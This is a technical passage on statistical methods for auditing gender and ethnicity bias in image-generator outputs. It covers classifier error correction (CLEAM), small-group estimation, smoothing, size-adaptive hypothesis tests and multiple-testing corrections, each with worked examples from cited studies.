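σ² × (1/48 + 1/48) = σ²/24

If the auditor instead keeps m of the original 48 images, the variance of the difference from the full set is σ² × (1/m − 1/48). This also equals σ²/24 when the auditor keeps 16 images and removes 32. The 31.3% change is therefore a better guide than the 10.5% change to how much repeated audits vary.

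### Distances between categories

The Wasserstein distance requires a number for each category so that the distance between any two is defined. This is not a problem for gender, because there is only one distance between the two categories and rescaling removes the effect of its size. For age it can be an advantage, since replacing young people with old ones counts as a larger change than replacing them with middle-aged ones.

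Ethnicity has no such order. Suppose the auditor numbers the six labels from 1 to 6 in prompt order, starting with White, and compares the output with equal shares. A generator that draws only White people is then 2.5 units from the target, while one that draws only Asian people, the third label, is 1.5 units away, even though both draw only one group. The total variation distance avoids this problem because it treats all categories as equally far apart. For gender, it gives the same rescaled values as the Wasserstein distance.

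Changing the target can reverse the result, as with MPR. When Shukla and colleagues replaced equal shares with the shares found in 48 real photos of computer programmers, the effect of balancing clothing on clothing itself changed from +0.88 to −0.79 for the Kandinsky model. The programmers in the photos mostly wore informal clothes, so an even mix of formal and informal clothing moved the output away from the new target.

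### Labeling errors

Shukla and colleagues also changed some of MiniGPT-v2's answers at random. With 5% of the answers wrong, the scores changed by 10%, and with 10% wrong, they changed by 17.3%. For gender, such errors pull every share toward 50%. If the error rate is r for both women and men, the distance from 50% shrinks to (1 − 2r) times its true value, and so does IS. A 5% error rate thus moves IS 10% closer to zero but does not change its sign.

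Real errors may not be spread so evenly. If the labeling model mistook South Asian women for men more often than other women, the errors could create the pattern the auditor is looking for. Shukla and colleagues respond that, in their experience, MiniGPT-v2 identifies gender almost perfectly. They expect its overall error rate to be below 18%. That figure is a rough estimate from a user study of a harder task, in which the model had to identify concepts in images without a fixed list of answers.

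Luo and colleagues' tests of other labeling models support the claim that gender is easier to label than race. On 1,000 generated images, five models without special training labeled gender correctly 87.2% to 100% of the time and race 71.4% to 88.5% of the time. This helps BiasConnect when it measures the effect of ethnicity on gender, because the prompt sets the ethnicity and only gender needs a label. Measuring the effect of gender on ethnicity requires the less reliable race labels.

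### When the prompt names the ethnicity

Adding an ethnicity to a prompt can change more than the ethnicity of the people shown. This is partly why, as the first section explained, women's share of an ethnic group can depend on whether the prompt names that group. In Shukla's thesis, "an old man at a church" produced somber, seated White men, while "an Asian old man at a church" produced smiling, standing men in brighter scenes. Shukla lists this as a general limitation of the approach, because social traits are often linked and hard to change one at a time.

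A model may also fail to depict the ethnicity added to the prompt. If it generated White athletes for the South Asian prompt, BiasConnect would still count them as South Asian. An auditor could detect this by comparing the prompt with the ethnicity label that MiniGPT-v2 already assigns to each figure.

Finally, the pooled set gives every ethnicity the same weight, but few populations are split evenly. If generator A's figures were 60% White, 36% Black and 4% South Asian, and each group's share of women stayed the same, women would be 34% of the total and IS would be −0.07 instead of −0.25.

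## CLEAM and the correction of classifier errors

The random errors that Shukla and colleagues added pulled every gender share toward 50%. Real classifiers make uneven errors, which can move a share in either direction even if the classifier is highly accurate. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested a gender classifier with an average accuracy of about 97%. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from one image generator, but the classifier's labels gave a share of 61.0%, an error of 4.98% relative to the true share. A correction called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement) raised the estimate to 63.8% and cut the relative error to 0.62%.

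### The hand-labeled images

To find the true shares of female and male faces, Teo and colleagues collected about 9,000 faces each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, two generators that need no text prompt, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labeled each face female, male or unidentifiable, and the majority label counted as the truth. The workers agreed unanimously on 97% of the StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin images and 99% of the Stable Diffusion images. The researchers discarded the unidentifiable faces, which were 3% and 1% of the images, respectively.

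They then drew 30 random batches of 400 images and averaged the classifiers' results:

| Images | Classifier | Women, by hand | Women, by classifier | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16 | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| StyleSwin | ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | CLIP | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
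| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | CLIP | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

Teo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on celebrity photographs. CLIP is a general model that scores how well an image matches a text, so they used it without training and checked whether "A photo of a female" or "A photo of a male" matched each image better.

Some of the reported corrected figures are slightly closer to the hand-labeled shares than they should be. Applying the correction to the published inputs gives 62.6% for VGG-16 and 18.3% for "an individual," which are still much closer to those shares than the uncorrected figures.

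### Deriving the correction

Let p be the true share of women, a0 the proportion of women the classifier labels correctly, and a1 the proportion of men it labels correctly. The faces labeled "woman" are the women it recognizes plus the men it misreads:

observed = p × a0 + (1 − p) × (1 − a1)

Subtracting (1 − a1) from both sides leaves p × (a0 + a1 − 1) on the right, so

p = (observed − (1 − a1)) / (a0 + a1 − 1)

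For ResNet-18, a0 is 0.947 and a1 is 0.983, which gives (0.610 − 0.017)/0.930 = 0.638. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The derivation also shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to measurement error. ResNet-18 misclassified 5.3% of women but only 1.7% of men, and most of the faces were women, so it counted far more women as men than men as women. These errors cancel only if the two numbers are equal. When Teo and colleagues measured the share of faces with black hair, two classifiers with the same average accuracy of 88% had relative errors of 6.84% and 11.98%, because the second misclassified more of the black-haired majority.

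Teo and colleagues argue that these errors cast doubt on earlier debiasing research, which reported improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, less than the 4.98% error. But the error in a single share does not carry over in full to a comparison of two shares. If the same classifier labels the output before and after debiasing with the same error rates, the term (1 − a1) cancels, and the measured change is the true change multiplied by (a0 + a1 − 1). The classifier then understates a real improvement but does not produce a false one. In the paper's reanalysis of one debiasing method, women's share fell by 4.7 points before correction and 4.8 points after it.

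### A small cell

The formula also works for belonging to a cell, such as "Black woman" against everyone else. Suppose 2% of a generator's figures belong to a cell, and the classifier detects 90% of them but also assigns 2% of all other figures to the cell. The measured share is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.018 + 0.0196 = 0.0376

or about 3.8%, nearly twice the true value. The correction recovers the true share: (0.0376 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.02.

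CLEAM corrects the count of figures in a cell but does not identify which figures belong there. More than half of the figures in the measured cell come from other groups, so an auditor who compared this small group's clothing or expressions with another group's would still be judging the small group mostly by the wrong people.

### The effect on variance

Dividing by (a0 + a1 − 1) also magnifies random error. If the error rates are known exactly, the variance of the corrected share is the variance of the observed share divided by (a0 + a1 − 1)². For ResNet-18, this raises the variance by 16%. For VGG-16, which recognized 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, it almost doubles the variance, so the auditor would need almost twice as many images for the same precision. When a0 + a1 = 1, the classifier does no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

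In practice, researchers estimate the error rates from a limited number of test faces. If they test m₀ women and m₁ men and generate n images, the variance is approximately

[observed × (1 − observed)/n + p² × a0(1 − a0)/m₀ + (1 − p)² × a1(1 − a1)/m₁] / (a0 + a1 − 1)²

In the 2% example, a0 refers to members of the cell and a1 to everyone else. With 1,000 generated images and perfect labels, the 95% margin of error would be 0.9 percentage points. With the imperfect classifier, it is 1.3 points if the error rates are known and 1.9 points, about as large as the share itself, if they are estimated from 500 test faces of each kind. Even with an unlimited number of generated images, the margin would be 1.4 points because the uncertainty about false positives would remain. The corrected share can be negative if the classifier assigns less than 2% of the images to the cell.

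CLEAM calculates its intervals as if the classifier's error rates were known exactly. In the main results for StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, the 95% intervals contain the hand-labeled share in only 11 of 16 cases. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow, even though the corrected shares are close to the truth.

### From two classes to cells

The main paper covers only attributes with two values, such as female and male. In an appendix, Teo and colleagues extend the correction to three labels but do not test it. The extension uses a confusion matrix, M, in which each column stands for a true category and each row for an assigned one. An entry is the proportion of the column's figures that receive the row's label, so every column adds up to 1. If p is the list of true shares, the list of observed shares is

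observed = M × p, and therefore p = M⁻¹ × observed

The inverse matrix M⁻¹ undoes the mixing. The categories can also be cells. If the classifier never confuses ethnicities, the matrix separates into one block per ethnicity, and the auditor can apply the two-class formula within each block. Otherwise, the classifier can confuse any cell with any other.

The number of error rates grows quickly with the number of cells. Wei and colleagues' 24 cells would require a matrix with 552 independent rates. An auditor could reduce these to 20 by assuming that the classifier's gender, ethnicity and age errors are unrelated and that each depends only on its own attribute. But this assumes that the classifier misreads the gender of Black women as often as that of White women, which an intersectional audit has to check.

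Without correction, errors also grow with the number of cells. Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, simulated generators by drawing celebrity photographs in chosen proportions. They scored each set by its distance from an equal split across cells, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The average error that the classifier introduced into this score rose from 0.018 with two cells to 0.116 with the 16 cells formed by combining gender, black hair, smiling and bangs.

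Researchers had inverted confusion matrices before CLEAM. Teo and colleagues compared their method with one such technique, black box shift estimation, which reduced the 4.98% error only to 3.38%. Given the same error rates, the two methods should give the same answer for two classes. The difference probably comes from Teo and colleagues' implementation, which uses the older method's weights in place of a0 and a1.

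### Errors that differ by group

The best-known evidence that gender classifiers make more errors on some groups than others comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). The study tested three commercial classifiers on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The worst classifier misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women (roughly 94 of about 270), while none misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

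Dark skin alone did not explain the errors. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports that all three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, but one did best on darker-skinned men. A follow-up, *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), tested the role of hair because most misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. According to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), Muthukumar later concluded that skin type had little effect on the classifiers' decisions. If hairstyle matters, an error rate for Black women measured on one set of images may not apply to a generator that depicts them with different hairstyles.

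These systems are long out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. Suppose a classifier misreads the gender of 20% of Black women and 2% of everyone else, and a generator draws women and men equally often in every ethnic group. Among Black faces, the measured share of women is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41

Among the other faces it is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.50. The audit therefore reports a 9-percentage-point gap that exists only in the labels. Generating more images would make this false result look more certain.

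A correction based on overall error rates barely improves the estimate for Black faces. If a tenth of the women are Black, the classifier recognizes 96.2% of all women and 98% of all men. With those rates, the corrected share of women among Black faces is (0.41 − 0.02)/0.942, or 41.4%. The same rates correct the share of women in the whole output from 49.1% to 50%, so the correction would appear to have worked. The correction for Black faces needs the separate rates for Black women and Black men, which give the right share of (0.41 − 0.02)/0.78, or 50%.

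### FairFace on synthetic faces

Wei and colleagues tested their classifier, FairFace, on faces from the same eight models they audited. They generated 100 faces per model for each combination of gender, five races and five age groups, 40,000 in total, and treated the gender, race and age given in the prompt as the correct labels. They also tested FairFace on 739 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, and compared it with DeepFace, the classifier that Balestri and Gupta and Brown used.

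| Test | FairFace, photographs | FairFace, generated faces | DeepFace, generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.0% | 99.2% | 81.3% |
| Race, five classes | 86.6% | 78.9% | 75.8% |
| Race, four classes | 90.0% | 87.9% | 80.2% |

The published results do not break down gender errors by race, but the overall accuracy limits how high the error rate for any one group can be. FairFace mislabeled the gender of 0.8% of the 40,000 faces, or about 320. A tenth of the faces came from prompts for Black women, so even if all the errors were in this group, its error rate would be 8%. For faces with an emotion, FairFace mislabeled up to 3% of women. If all the mislabeled women were Black, the error rate for Black women could reach 15%.

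An 8% error rate would not explain the largest gap in the face audit. FairFace labeled 32% of Wan2.1's Black faces and 51% of its other faces as women. For errors alone to produce that gap, the classifier would have to label at least 37% of Wan2.1's Black women as men. In the test set, that would be about 185 of the 500 faces from Wan2.1's prompts for Black women, more than half of all the gender errors across eight models. This is unlikely, but only a table of gender errors by race and model could rule it out.

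The test may also be easier than the audit, because a prompt for "a young Black woman" may produce more typical, less ambiguous faces than a prompt for "a person". On the other hand, if a model generated a man when prompted for a woman, the test would count FairFace's correct label as an error.

### Why three groups became "Others"

In the race test, FairFace was markedly less accurate on Indian and Latino faces than on the other groups. Wei and colleagues therefore merged these two labels with Middle Eastern in a category called "Others." Merging labels can only raise accuracy, since confusing one with another no longer counts as an error. The gain was 9 percentage points for generated faces but only about 3 for photographs, so Indian and Latino faces may be harder to tell apart in generated images. None of the 40,000 test faces came from prompts for Middle Eastern people.

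The researchers showed 300 generated faces to 19 volunteers to find out whether people could do better. The volunteers' answers matched the prompt for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of White faces. But the volunteers labeled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and they chose Latino and Middle Eastern almost equally often for Latino faces.

Wei and colleagues also measured how far apart the groups lie in FairFace's internal representation. White, Black and Asian faces were clearly separated, while the three merged groups overlapped. This overlap is weak support for the merger because it comes from the classifier whose errors it is meant to explain. The volunteers provide more independent evidence, though the generative models may have failed to draw the groups distinctly. In some models, faces from prompts for Indian people closely resembled Latino faces.

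Merging groups that a classifier can hardly distinguish also avoids a large increase in variance from the correction. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of Indian faces and 55% of Latino faces correctly and mislabels the rest of each group as the other. Then a0 + a1 − 1 is only 0.15, and correcting the two shares would multiply their variance by about 44.

Merging the groups hides any gender gap between them. If women were 20% of a generator's Indian faces, 50% of its Latino faces and 80% of its Middle Eastern faces, and the groups were equally large, "Others" would appear balanced. Merging also hides whether one of the groups is missing. The share of "Others" fell by 9.9 percentage points when the prompt specified a surprised person and rose by 4.7 points when it specified an angry one. Wei and colleagues decline to interpret these shifts because they cannot tell which group caused them.

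The merged category, "Others," may also contain White faces. With some prompts for White people, FairFace labeled only 70% to 80% of the faces as White, depending on the emotion. It almost never confused White with Asian, so many of the remaining faces probably ended up in "Others," and the gender split in that category could partly reflect that of White faces.

### Error rates that do not transfer

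CLEAM requires the classifier's error rates on the generated images being audited, but auditors usually have these rates only for photographs. Teo and colleagues found that the two sets of rates were similar. For ResNet-18 on StyleGAN2, using rates from generated faces instead of photographs reduced CLEAM's relative error only from 0.62% to 0.44%. This was a favorable test, because the classifier and the generator were trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits.

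Even there, some rates changed. ResNet-18 misclassified 1.7% of men in photographs but 3.4% of the men StyleSwin generated. This change matters little for a large group, but it matters more for the 2% cell. If the classifier wrongly assigned 3.4% of other figures to that cell and the auditor still assumed an error rate of 2%, the "corrected" share would be 3.6%.

FairFace's gender error rate, by contrast, fell from 3.0% on photographs to 0.8% on generated faces. If FairFace labeled 10% of a generator's figures as women, and it misclassified women and men equally often, the corrected share of women would be 7.4% using the error rate for photographs and 9.3% using the rate for generated faces.

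Error rates can also differ between sets of generated images. DeepFace got the gender wrong for nearly 19% of Wei and colleagues' test faces. In Balestri's study, it labeled 93.7% of Gemini's figures as women, so it cannot have missed more than about 7% of the women there unless it also misread many men. For one GPT Image prompt, it labeled 0.8% of the figures as women, so at most 0.8% of them were men misread as women. The test faces included children and came from other models, either of which could explain the difference. Correcting Balestri's results with error rates from Wei and colleagues' test would make them less accurate.

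### Vision-language models as labelers

CLIP is a vision-language model, meaning that it connects images with text. Auditors increasingly use such models instead of specialized classifiers, as Shukla and colleagues did with MiniGPT-v2. These models can handle new categories without further training, but they do not come with a validation set that matches the audit. Teo and colleagues had to estimate CLIP's error rates from celebrity photographs, and they warn that the correction would be undermined if those photographs did not match the generated images well.

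CLIP correctly classified 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men in the photographs. Its relative error for "an individual" was still 9.14%, because Stable Diffusion generated mostly men and the few misclassified as women noticeably increased a small count of women. Luo and colleagues' tests found lower accuracy for race than for gender, which suggests that ethnicity would need larger corrections.

Tang and colleagues took a majority vote of three vision-language models, which removes errors only if the models make them on different images. If each model misclassifies 20% of images of Black women, the majority is wrong on about 10% of them when the errors are independent, but on 20% when all three models misclassify the same images. Agreement between models therefore cannot replace a check against people's judgments.

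### Hand-labeling a subsample

The most direct solution to the transfer problem is to hand-label a random part of the audit's own images. These labels can supply the error rates for CLEAM, or the auditor can use them to adjust the classifier's result directly:

estimate = classifier's share in all images + (hand-labeled share − classifier's share) in the subsample

This adjustment does not require error rates from another dataset. In the example with 20% errors for Black women, suppose the auditor hand-labels 200 Black faces and has classifier labels for many thousands more. The adjusted estimate of the share of women has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the hand labels alone. Despite their bias, the classifier's labels reduce the margin of error as much as almost 300 additional hand labels would.

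A random subsample of the whole output would contain few members of a rare cell. The auditor could instead check every face that the classifier labels Black, only 200 images for Wan2.1. That would correct the gender labels and remove faces from other groups, but it would miss any Black women whom the classifier labeled as another ethnicity. To find them, the auditor also needs a random sample of the remaining images.

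Human labels are also biased. Teo and colleagues note that annotators' cultural backgrounds influence their labels, and they recommend recruiting a diverse group. The near-unanimous agreement in their study is also specific to judging gender from clear portraits. Wei and colleagues' volunteers would not have labeled Latino or Middle Eastern faces reliably.

### When there is no correct label

Every correction of this kind assumes that each face has a true category, but a generated face has only the category that its prompt names or that viewers perceive. Wei and colleagues therefore describe their gender results as shares of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces. If viewers disagree about a face, a0 and a1 depend on whose judgment counts as correct.

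Ethnicity labels also differ between countries and change over time. Partly for this reason, and because skin tone varies widely within a racial category, Buolamwini and Gebru grouped people by skin type instead. Skin type is easier to judge from an image, but it would put a dark-skinned South Asian woman and a dark-skinned Black woman in the same cell, hiding any gap between their ethnic groups.

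Binary gender labels leave some figures without a correct category. A two-label classifier has to label an androgynous figure as a woman or a man, and the label doesn't show that the classifier was uncertain. If the auditor adds a third true category, the confusion matrix has three columns but only two rows, so it has no inverse. For example, a set of 40% women, 40% men and 20% androgynous figures would look the same as a set of half women and half men if the androgynous figures were split evenly between the two labels. Wei and colleagues argue that including non-binary people requires different methods, such as audits conducted with them, rather than a more accurate classifier.

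## Estimates and tests for groups with few outputs

Even with perfect labels, an audit has sampling error, which is largest for the groups that appear least. With the plain prompt, FLUX drew 88 Black faces in Wei and colleagues' set of 1,000, or 8.8%. Any estimate of women's share among them depends on those 88 faces alone. For a share p among n figures, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

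The margin is widest when p is 0.5, where 88 faces give about 10 percentage points either way. At the 22.7% that FLUX produced, it is about 9 points. A margin of 5 points at p = 0.5 requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or 385 Black faces. At the rate FLUX produced Black faces, that would take about 4,400 images.

Wei and colleagues consider 1,000 images per prompt enough because the 95% intervals for almost all their divergences are less than 0.03 wide. Those divergences use all 1,000 images, but the share of women among FLUX's Black faces uses only the images of Black faces, and its interval is about 0.18 wide.

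### Zero counts

The formula fails when a count is zero, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no such figure in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

SANA's result of no Black faces in 1,000 is therefore compatible with a true share of up to 0.3%. For the 1,600 Gemini images without a Black figure in Balestri's study, the limit is 0.19%.

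Wei and colleagues interpret their zero counts as complete absence rather than measurement noise. That is true of the images they collected, but a model that generated one young Black woman in every 400 faces would produce none in about 8% of samples of 1,000 faces.

Bootstrapping cannot measure this uncertainty, because it resamples only the existing images, so a count of zero stays zero in every resample. It is also unreliable for very small counts. Kolors generated three women in 1,000 faces when the prompt was in Chinese, and the published bootstrap interval runs from 0.00% to 0.70%. That interval includes zero, which cannot be the true share because the model did generate women. An exact binomial interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%.

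A zero within a small group is even weaker evidence. Proteus generated nine Black faces, Kolors three and Hunyuan one, and none were women. The upper limits for women's share of these models' Black faces are 28%, 63% and 95%. The share is undefined for SANA, which generated no Black faces.

### When more images or identity prompts help

Generating more images works well for groups that make up at least a few percent of the output. At the observed rates, getting 385 Black faces would take about 1,900 images from Wan2.1 and 2,800 from SD3, but 43,000 from Proteus and 385,000 from Hunyuan. The Hunyuan figure is a guess based on one face, and the 95% interval for that model's rate implies anything from about 70,000 to 15 million images.

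Identity prompts, which name the group, produce 385 Black faces in roughly 385 images. That gives an auditor enough faces to measure what users get when they name the group. These results cannot replace the missing figures for a neutral prompt, because naming a group can also change the gender split.

The main sample of 10,000 personas in *LLM GerryMandering* left 47 combinations of caste and economic status with fewer than 50 personas each, too few for the paper's test. The researchers also used a targeted design, comparing versions of the same persona that differed only in the attributes under study, and found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of 13 open models.

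Auditors can also leave out small groups, but the audit then provides no information about them. New York City's rule for hiring tools allows this for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

### Pulling a small cell toward the rest

Suppose an auditor has only five figures in a cell, one of them a woman, and cannot get more. The raw share is 20%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.5% to 72%. Smoothing combines this share with a target:

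estimate = (x + k × m)/(n + k)

Here x is the number of women, n the number of figures in the cell, m the target share and k the strength of the pull. The estimate equals the share of women after adding k imaginary figures, of whom a share m are women. For a cell with one woman among five figures, if women are 50% of the whole output and k is 10, the estimate is (1 + 5)/(5 + 10), or 40%. The corresponding Bayesian 95% interval runs from 18% to 65%.

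The pull weakens as real figures accumulate. This table keeps the raw share at 20% and the target at 50%:

| Figures in the cell | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.6% | 40.0% | 47.3% |
| 50 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| 500 | 20.1% | 20.6% | 22.7% |

Foulds and colleagues add a constant to every count to keep ε finite, which is a special case in which the target is always an equal split. That target can mislead when the generator's whole output is far from balanced. Proteus produced nine Black men and no Black women, so adding 1 to each count gives an estimate of 9% women, three times the 3% in the model's whole output.

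Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, warn that large smoothing constants bias the estimate and small ones don't solve the shortage of data. They compared three ways of estimating ε on synthetic data with six groups, one of which made up 5% of the records. A Bayesian estimate, which averages ε over many plausible sets of group rates, had the lowest error at every sample size. Bootstrapping did slightly worse than plain smoothing on small datasets, because resamples can omit the rare group. For example, a resample of Hunyuan's 1,000 faces would omit its one Black face 37% of the time.

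The data can also determine the strength of the pull. In the version of empirical Bayes that Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) use in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, the cell's own share gets a weight of

weight = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is the variance of the true shares between groups, and σ² is the variance of a single observation, which is 0.25 for an even gender split. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the weight for five figures is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.05), or 0.31, and the estimate is 41%. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the estimate rises to 49%. An audit with four ethnicity labels has only four shares from which to estimate τ², so the size of the pull is also uncertain.

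### Borrowing from cells that share an attribute

With more attributes, the target can be more specific than an overall average. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, propose a hierarchical logistic regression. For generated faces, it could take the form

log odds(woman | cell s) = c + Σ (effects of the attribute values in s) + uₛ

The cell's own departure, uₛ, comes from a normal distribution centered on zero. If the attributes were ethnicity and the emotion in the prompt, the model would estimate women's share among angry Black faces partly from angry faces of other ethnicities and Black faces with other emotions. When the cell has little data, uₛ stays near zero and the estimate stays close to what the separate effects predict, but the estimate can move toward the cell's observed share as the data grow.

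Foulds and colleagues tested the method on census records and on COMPAS. In the census data, the combinations of gender, nationality and race had a median of 172 records, but the smallest had only five. The table shows the average error in ε when the models used 1% of each dataset:

| Method | Census | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression without uₛ | 0.57 | 0.21 |
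| Hierarchical regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The hierarchical model had lower error than smoothing on both datasets, but on COMPAS the regression without cell-specific departures had even lower error. The true ε is unknown, so these errors are distances from the median of all the models' estimates on the full data.

Herlihy and colleagues also use regression, but with a penalty on the coefficients. Their method chooses θ to minimize

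Σₐ (1/σₐ²) × (predicted shareₐ − observed shareₐ)² + λ × Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The first sum gives less weight to cells with a larger sampling variance σₐ², usually the small ones. The coefficients θ include one for each attribute value and one for each cell, so the model can represent any interaction. When λ is 0, the model returns the raw shares, and when λ is very large, it gives every cell the same average. Cross-validation selects a value in between by testing how well the model predicts held-out data at each λ.

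To check their estimates against known values, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 records from about 74,000 hospital admissions. They estimated how well a classifier predicted readmission for 32 combinations of race, age and gender, almost half of which had fewer than 25 patients in a sample. The regression was much more accurate than raw estimates for small groups, but so were two simpler shrinkage methods, one of them empirical Bayes. The regression had a clearer advantage in its confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

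### Tests that adapt to group size

An auditor may only need to know whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compare the outcome rate in a group with the rate among everyone else. For gender within ethnicity, this takes four counts: women and men in the group, and women and men outside it. If all four are at least 30, the method uses a Wald test, which relies on the normal approximation:

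gap ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test. It adds 1 to each of the four counts, draws many plausible sets of shares from the resulting Dirichlet distribution, and computes the gap for each. The result counts as a disparity if the range of the middle 95% of the gaps excludes zero.

The Wald interval can be far too narrow for tiny groups. For a group of two people in census data, it ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, and bootstrapping gave the same result. The Bayesian interval with a flat prior ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points, but priors based on the training data lowered its upper limit to between 0 and 4 points. For a group of 1,522 people, all the methods gave nearly the same interval.

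The next table applies the method to Wei and colleagues' counts. The gap is women's share among the other faces minus their share among Black faces, in percentage points.

| Model | Black women / Black men | Gap | 95% interval | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 20 / 68 | 15 | 4 to 23 | Bayesian |
| SD3 | 6 / 133 | 15 | 10 to 18 | Bayesian |
| Qwen | 19 / 182 | 4 | −1 to 8 | Bayesian |
| Wan2.1 | 64 / 136 | 19 | 12 to 26 | Wald |
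| Proteus | 0 / 9 | 3 | −28 to 3 | Bayesian |

The gaps for FLUX, SD3 and Wan2.1 are larger than chance would explain and Qwen's is not, as in the earlier comparison with the models' own baselines. The lack of a significant gap for Qwen and Proteus is not evidence that the shares are equal.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. If half of a generator's figures are men, the test detects a shortage of women in a group of ten only if at least nine are men. If 90% are men, the test can't detect a shortage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the group has no women. Ferrara and colleagues call the region below such limits the "no-power" zone. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), includes this work and argues that fixed thresholds often flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

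### Penalizing only the gaps that exceed chance

A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish a barely significant gap from a large one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the size-adaptive intervals to compute a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. FLUX and SD3 have almost the same observed gap in the table above, but FLUX's significant excess is 4 points and SD3's is 10. Qwen's is zero.

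The paper also uses this idea to train classifiers. Its regularizer, SAFER, adds a fairness penalty to the usual prediction error. In simplified form, the penalty for each group is

max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × standard error)

SAFER uses a smooth version of this function and adds a small penalty for every gap, so it mainly penalizes disparities that the data support.

On a German credit dataset with 500 training records and 32 groups, almost no disparity was statistically significant. SAFER kept the prediction error, measured as log loss, at about 0.53 even with a strong fairness penalty. Without the significance threshold, the error rose to about 0.69, the same as assigning every applicant a 50% chance, because the penalty also corrected gaps that could have been noise.

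As the paper acknowledges, the threshold also means that SAFER may leave a real disparity in a small group almost uncorrected. When used as a metric, significant excess can also give a lower score when the sample is smaller. With 250 images instead of 1,000, FLUX's 15-point gap would no longer be significant and its score would fall to zero. Unless the auditor fixes the sample size in advance, the metric would therefore violate Himmelreich and colleagues' requirement that a metric not discourage data collection.

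### Testing many cells together

If an auditor tests 24 independent cells at the 5% level and no real disparities exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each cell needs a p-value below 0.05/24, about 0.002. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. But detecting the same gap with 80% probability then takes roughly twice as many images as it would without the correction.

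The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the cells it flags. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × i/m, where i is its rank, and flags that cell and all those before it. If the three smallest of 24 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and the rest exceed 0.05, Bonferroni flags one cell and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses Benjamini–Hochberg to count violations, but its significant-excess scores have no such correction.

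*LLM GerryMandering* instead estimates how large the largest result among its 738 cells would be by chance. It fits a model without interactions and randomly flips the signs of the residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted answers. This preserves the separate effects of each attribute but cancels any interactions. It repeats this 2,000 times, records the largest standardized result each time, and flags a cell only if its actual result exceeds 95% of those maxima. Because all the cells in each repetition come from the same simulated data, the threshold accounts for the relationships between them.

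In synthetic data without interactions, this method flagged an average of 0.09 cells per dataset, while a common rule that compares each combination with its separate attributes flagged 66.1. The new method still raised at least one false alarm in 8.7% of datasets, above the intended 5%. Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale increased that rate to 20%, because rounding itself creates small interactions.

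The number of tests must include every cell the auditor would have been willing to report, not only the most striking one. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models, chooses which subgroups to display by combining their ranks for statistical significance and size of disparity, so a large gap in a tiny group does not automatically come first.

### Why 1,600 images may not count as 1,600

All these calculations assume that the outputs are independent. An image generator usually starts from random noise set by a number called a seed. With the same prompt, settings and seed, it normally produces the same image, so a thousand repetitions would count as only one observation.

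Wei and colleagues state both that all experiments used the fixed seed 1024 and that no seed was fixed. Both statements could be true if 1024 only started a sequence of different random numbers. Their results vary, so the model did not generate the same face a thousand times, but an audit should still record the seed for each image.

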